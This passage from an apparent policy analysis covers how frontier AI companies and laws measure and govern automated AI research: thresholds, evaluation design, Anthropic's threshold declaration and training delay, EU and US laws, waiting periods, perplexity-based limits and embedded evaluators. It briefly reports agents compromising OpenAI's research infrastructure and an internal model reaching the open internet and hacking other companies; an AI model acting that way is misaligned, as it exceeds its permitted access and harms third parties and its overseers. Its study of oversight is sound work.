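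A precise rule can also be weak. METR quotes a framework in which xAI would release a model that was dishonest less than half the time on a particular benchmark. Outsiders could easily check this, but a model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

The two approaches work well together when the rule starts the process and experts finish it. Magic, a company that builds coding models, committed to a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities once a model scored over 50% on a public coding benchmark. That score would require the company to investigate, even though it wouldn't show that the model was dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends separating the people who run the tests from those who decide how to respond, so that project deadlines have less influence on the results.

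The company also has to decide in advance what happens if the experts can't agree. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biological risk as a precaution, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. A similar presumption for automated research would require a company to show that its model was below the threshold. The case for this gets stronger as models saturate the easy tests, because without the presumption a company benefits from a lack of good tests.

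### Testing models or companies

Most companies assess one model at a time. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max didn't reach the company's High level for self-improvement. Assessing each model separately gives the company a result when it needs one, before release, and makes clear which model the safeguards apply to.

It is less suitable for automated research, which also depends on how many agents a company runs, what tools they have and how much compute they get. All of these can change without a new model. Small improvements can also add up unnoticed if testers compare each model only with the one before. Six releases that are each 30% better than the last would all look like minor updates, but together they amount to a 4.8-fold improvement, which is the entire warning margin in the first example. Comparing every model with the same fixed reference would prevent this.

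METR (2025) planned to periodically assess each company as a whole for the risk of losing control of its AI systems, using real-world effects and information from the company as well as tests. Its work at Anthropic in 2026 showed that an evaluator can learn much more this way, but the work took eleven weeks. A company could start using a much more capable model the day after such an assessment ended, so it makes sense to combine regular company assessments with a short test of any new model before staff start using it widely.

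### Public or secret tasks

Public tasks let anyone repeat a test and look for mistakes in it. But models may see the answers in training, as happened when Opus 4.7 recalled known improvements in METR's speedrun test, and developers can tune their models to do well on them. Secret tasks reduce these problems but make the results harder to check, which is why Anterola and colleagues object to companies' reliance on private tests.

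Open Philanthropy proposes publishing some tasks, keeping a matching set private, and comparing a model's scores on the two. If a model completes 80% of the public tasks but only 60% of equally difficult private ones, its training data probably included the public tasks or very similar ones. When the evaluation is used for a threshold, an independent evaluator should hold the private set. If the company holds it, outsiders can't check the result without trusting the company.

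### What forecasters need

A threshold test needs only tasks with a difficulty close to the threshold. Its designers can replace those tasks whenever they find better ones, and can give the newest model the best available tools. Forecasters need results on the same tasks over several years, from weak models as well as strong ones. They also benefit from partial credit, which can show that one model has improved on another even when both fail a task.

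Forecasters also need someone to keep old models available and retest them with new tools, even though the results don't affect any current release. Suppose last year's model had a time horizon of 20 hours and this year's has 40, a twofold rise. New tools then raise this year's model to 60 hours, which is the right number to compare with a threshold. The same tools would have raised last year's model to 30 hours, so the rise is still twofold, but it looks threefold if nobody retests the old model.

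Thresholds based on the pace of progress need these records too. Anterola and colleagues recommend checking how each benchmark added to a capabilities index changes the trend, because a new set of tasks could otherwise push a company past the threshold without any change in its models.

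## What decisions and legal duties follow from the results?

When Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, it had to decide what to do next. Its rivals, its investors and several governments had an interest in that decision, but few had any power over it.

### From the test team to a decision

A developer's own staff see a test result first. METR's comparison of safety policies shows that an internal Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI approves the descriptions of possible harm on which the thresholds are based. The group also advises the company's leadership, which makes the decisions. Anthropic puts results in a system card for each model and in company-wide Risk Reports, which the chief executive must approve. Neither company needs a regulator's permission to continue its research.

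Zinner compared three versions of Anthropic's share prospectus from that autumn. In the first, dated 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that it had already noticed one late. In the 10 November version, Anthropic declared the threshold met and removed a sentence saying that it hadn't designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, put that model below the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The two statements can both be true, because the card covers one model and the prospectus covers the pace Anthropic expects from future ones.

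Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company that sells shares has to warn investors about serious risks, so securities law probably did more than any AI law to make the declaration public. But Anthropic didn't specify in the prospectus which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. It wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

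### What has changed since August

Later in November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying training its next model by six weeks. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company had moved dozens of people from model development to security, alignment and monitoring, and was now moving well over 100 more. Smaller research projects would continue. Anthropic would review its progress in January and extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied.

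Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay, which distinguishes it from OpenAI's pauses in the summer. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August, it restricted Astra after a measurement of hacking ability, not of the ability to do AI research.

| Decision | What prompted it | Did a measurement of AI research prompt it? |
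|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face incident | No |
| OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research environments | Early evidence of Critical hacking ability | No |
| Anthropic declared its threshold met | The pace of progress it expected | Yes, but Anthropic was still working out the consequences |
| Anthropic delayed its next training run | Amodei's wish to give safety work more time | Possibly; Amodei hasn't publicly tied it to the threshold |
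| Anthropic kept new, more capable models out of capabilities research for 14 days | A trial of a rule that Amodei wants in law | Not directly; the rule applies without a threshold being met |

The declaration and the six-week delay are plausibly linked. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish said Anthropic would announce new safety measures along with its promised analysis of the acceleration. But Business Today and Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* both report the delay without mentioning the threshold. There is still no clear public case since August of a company changing its training, security or releases because a measurement of AI research ability reached a level set in advance.

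The six-week delay would also cover only about a quarter of the time needed to build safeguards that take six months. Researchers can keep finding improvements during the delay and use them all when the large training run starts. In August, most of the compute that OpenAI's restrictions took from Astra went to other models, which suggests that limiting one model or one training run slows a company down less than it appears to.

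### European law

The EU's AI Act has the heaviest penalties of the laws that apply to these models. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can comply with it. Under the Code's section on thresholds, which METR quotes, developers should define measurable levels of risk in terms of what a model can do. At least one of these levels must be beyond the model's present abilities.

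That last requirement could affect a company whose policy has a single threshold for automated AI research, as Anthropic's does. Once one of its models reached that threshold, the company would have to define a higher one. Anthropic's declaration concerns future models, so it doesn't trigger this requirement yet.

The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that developers should consider when they look for risks. It covers research inside a company less well, because the Act's duties apply mainly to models that a company places on the European market. A model used only to build its successors might fall outside those duties.

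Developers who follow the Code report on each model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and notify it of serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

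### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law doesn't explicitly require a threshold for automated AI research.

The California law also covers models that a company uses only internally. Developers must describe how they manage catastrophic risks from such use, and must normally send a summary of their risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents to the office, generally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

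New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

IFP points out that neither law requires any disclosure specific to automated AI research, so a company can comply without publishing how often its agents succeed or how much of the research they lead. IFP adds that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which a model it was using internally reached the open internet and hacked other companies.

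These laws enforce promises that companies write for themselves, so a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. In criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces, Nathan Calvin accuses Anthropic of doing this by writing a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He says the framework has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defends the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right about its contents, Anthropic's most detailed commitments on automated research are in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the state is less able to enforce.

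Illinois's SB 315 adds audits to this approach. In September, California also signed two bills on independent evaluation and audits, SB 813 and AB 1405, according to The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents*. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it described and followed its own rules for responding. This improves on self-reporting, but checking compliance can't make a weak framework stricter.

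### Bills in Congress

Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI by September, when OpenAI urged it to act before adjourning in December. In November, Mother Jones was still describing "congressional wrangling" over independent audits. IFP discusses three bills that would cover models inside companies.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to explain how they use risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model internally. They would also have to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, from 2025, would protect employees who report dangerous or illegal activities.

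The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, comes closest to a duty to report automated AI research. It covers an internal model that, "when unprompted", has shown that it can materially accelerate or automate such research. This condition could exclude most of what companies have measured so far, because their agents usually work on tasks researchers give them. The Act might therefore not cover a model that doubles the pace of research.

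| Law or bill | Names automated AI research? | Covers internal use? | Who receives the reports? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Yes, in the Code | Partly | AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | No | Yes | Office of Emergency Services; the public gets the framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Yes | Department of Financial Services; the public gets the framework | $1 million, then $3 million |
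| FRONTIER Act | Not in its reporting duties | Yes | Department of Commerce; the public gets the framework | Not yet law |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes | Yes | Federal government | Not yet law |

Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill, which leaked in the autumn. Mowshowitz describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Anthropic's bill would override so much state law that he didn't think it was clearly better than passing nothing. Calvin objected that the bill would make it extremely hard for the government to block a company's models. Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, and pointed out that he had publicly argued in June that the government should have the power to block releases.

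### Compulsory indicators

OpenAI wants the law to make companies publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Its June blueprint for a federal law, which Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, would have CAISI develop standards for independent assessments, so that policymakers could continually follow this progress. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but couldn't approve or block a release. OpenAI also called for a federal framework, similar to Illinois's SB 315, that would replace state laws on the same risks.

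In September, OpenAI asked Congress for more, including "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A gate would have to let someone stop a release. The June blueprint had ruled out giving CAISI that power, so the effect of the gates depends heavily on who would hold it.

Two weeks later, OpenAI also proposed international standards and, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (2026), asked the United States to take the lead. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), the standards would include shared measures of self-improvement and rules on human oversight that trigger an immediate review. National governments would decide whether to make the standards law, and OpenAI specified that they wouldn't amount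 to a licensing system.

IFP also wants companies to publish more of this information, including how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI, how often people intervene in agents' work, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. But it advises against legally requiring companies to disclose these figures. It would reserve legal duties for risk management and incidents, and rely on employees and industry bodies to encourage the other disclosures.

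OpenAI has the better argument here. A company whose research is accelerating dangerously has the strongest reason not to publish its figures, and IFP itself says that companies now release most of this information in a limited way or not at all. A legal duty to publish would work only if it specified the method, for example by requiring companies to rerun the same sample of old tasks with each new model.

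### Pacing and waiting periods

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "pace" automated AI development. IFP objects that "pace" is vague and proposes a conditional version, in which CAISI would first set thresholds for severe risk from automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute to safety research, protection against AI-related harm, or wider use of existing models.

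With this approach, people who disagree about whether AI research will accelerate can still agree on what to do if it does. But IFP doesn't propose the thresholds, which leaves the hardest parts for later. It argues that the government could already enforce limits at home, but that doing so alone might disadvantage American companies against Chinese ones. An international agreement would need technology to verify how each side used its chips, and IFP wants the government to start developing that technology now.

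*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes more direct limits. It calls for legislation with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, along with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and control of the overall pace. Business Today reports that one option is to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Safety work could start once the company approved the model for internal use. Regulators could also stop the training or deployment of a model that didn't meet safety requirements.

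A waiting period has more effect the faster research becomes. Suppose a company can't start developing its next model until it is allowed to use the latest one. The number of generations a year is then 365 / (development time + waiting time), with both times in days:

| Time to develop each model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
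| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

With a 60-day wait, a company could get through at most about six generations a year, however good its AI researchers became. The rule also doesn't require anyone to work out how much of any acceleration is due to AI. But the calculation overstates the effect, because a company could use its older models during the wait. It could also divide one large improvement into several small ones, none of which was "much more capable" than the last. Inspectors would also have to separate safety work from capabilities work, even though a repair to a training system can serve both.

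### A limit based on pretraining

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published on 22 November, suggests setting limits with a measure of how well a model predicts text. Models learn to do this in pretraining, before developers train them to reason or follow instructions. For each token (a word or part of a word) in text the model hasn't seen, testers record the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next. Then

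log-perplexity = −(average of ln p)

If the probabilities for three tokens were 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4, their negative logarithms would be 0.69, 0.80 and 0.92, which average 0.80. Perplexity, for which lower is better, is e raised to this average, here about 2.2. The model's uncertainty is then the same as if there were 2.2 equally likely tokens to choose from.

| Model or proposed range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity (arithmetic) |
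|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | About 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain log-perplexity until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He is mainly concerned that AI could start making fundamental improvements to pretraining as early as 2027, faster than safety research can keep up with. He attributes most of OpenAI's sharp improvement in 2026 to long-term research and investment in compute, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

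The measure has stayed useful while several generations of benchmarks have saturated, but it leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Time horizons grew from minutes to hours in that period, mostly because companies trained models to reason. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score could have let GPT-5.2 through.

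Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which affects the score. If one model divides a passage into 250 tokens with a log-perplexity of 0.8 per token, and another divides it into 200 tokens with a log-perplexity of 1.0, the total is 200 for both. They predict the passage equally well, but the first appears better. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, suggests measuring the error per byte of text instead. Microsoft could compare its own model directly with OpenAI's because it used the same tokens and had access to OpenAI's test data, which consists of internal code.

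PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), his proposal also doesn't settle how to measure the safety milestone or who would verify it. Perplexity would be useful to report now, but using it as the only basis for a limit would encourage companies to make their gains after pretraining instead.

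### Who checks the figures

Someone outside the company would have to check whichever measure a law used. Anthropic has committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Mother Jones reports that six METR staff are to have such access. McCandlish says this arrangement is separate from METR's eleven-week study of acceleration.

Anthropic compares the evaluators to bank examiners, but bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records. METR has only the access that a company agrees to give it. A company could withdraw that access after a critical report, or choose an evaluator it expected to be less critical. An evaluator that knows this may be tempted to soften a finding to protect its access, even if nobody asks it to.

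Personal ties add to the problem. METR disclosed that Anthropic offered one of the study's co-authors a job during the project, which the co-author declined. Under METR's revised policy, a researcher in that position would have to withdraw from the work. METR said none of its employees held shares in Anthropic at the time, but has acknowledged that some have strong social ties to people at AI companies. These disclosures help readers judge the risk, but they don't change who controls access.

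A law could give evaluators a right of entry and let a regulator choose or approve them. IFP also proposes that CAISI place its own staff inside the companies. Government staff would depend less on a company's goodwill, but CAISI would have to recruit people who understood the research, and its politically appointed leaders could pressure them too.

Anthropic redacted METR's report partly to avoid helping rivals go faster. This is a strong argument for keeping training methods secret, but a weaker one for withholding overall scores, which show a company's progress without revealing its methods. OpenAI accepted that its perplexity figures would help competitors judge its position, but decided that shared safety measures were more urgent. IFP thinks the leading companies in the United States and China already know most of the general technical facts.

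Zinner notes that the redacted material included forecasts of future models' scores, the kind of evidence Anthropic based its declaration on. Anthropic could give these forecasts to a regulator in confidence, as the FRONTIER Act would require for risk assessments, and publish only a summary. That would keep the details from rivals while letting the regulator check the declaration, which otherwise only Anthropic and its chosen reviewers could do.

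Securities law may delay further disclosure. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic is in a restricted period until 14 December after its share sale, and that investors could ask why any figure it published now hadn't been in the prospectus.

### Can such uncertain measurements support binding rules?

Critics of regulation can object that nobody measures the automation of AI research well enough to base a law on it, and substantial evidence supports them. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, yet Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. METR's team had some internal disagreements about the acceleration, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase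 in its own rate of progress, on a measure similar to the one that showed a doubling at Anthropic. A law that halted development once progress reached twice its old pace might stop one company and not another because they had measured their baselines differently.

The objection is convincing against automatic penalties or a compulsory halt at a precise number, but much less so against rules that require companies to measure and report. Suppose the evidence leaves a 40% chance that a company has crossed a threshold. Ordering it to stop training would be a serious mistake six times out of ten. Ordering an independent audit would do little harm if the company hadn't crossed the threshold, and could reveal the problem if it had.

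The measurements are also weak partly because companies hold the data and choose what to release. Waiting for better public evidence before requiring disclosure would mean relying on companies to produce it voluntarily. But a law could fix a poor measure in place for years and encourage companies to improve their scores on it. Regulators could reduce that risk by updating the measures regularly while still running the old ones for comparison.

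Stricter legal duties require more evidence. A waiting period for every much more capable model is stricter than an audit because it restricts research, but it requires less evidence than a halt because no one has to prove that AI has accelerated research. A regulator would still have to define "much more capable", and a company that had just spent billions of dollars on a model would have a strong incentive to dispute the definition.
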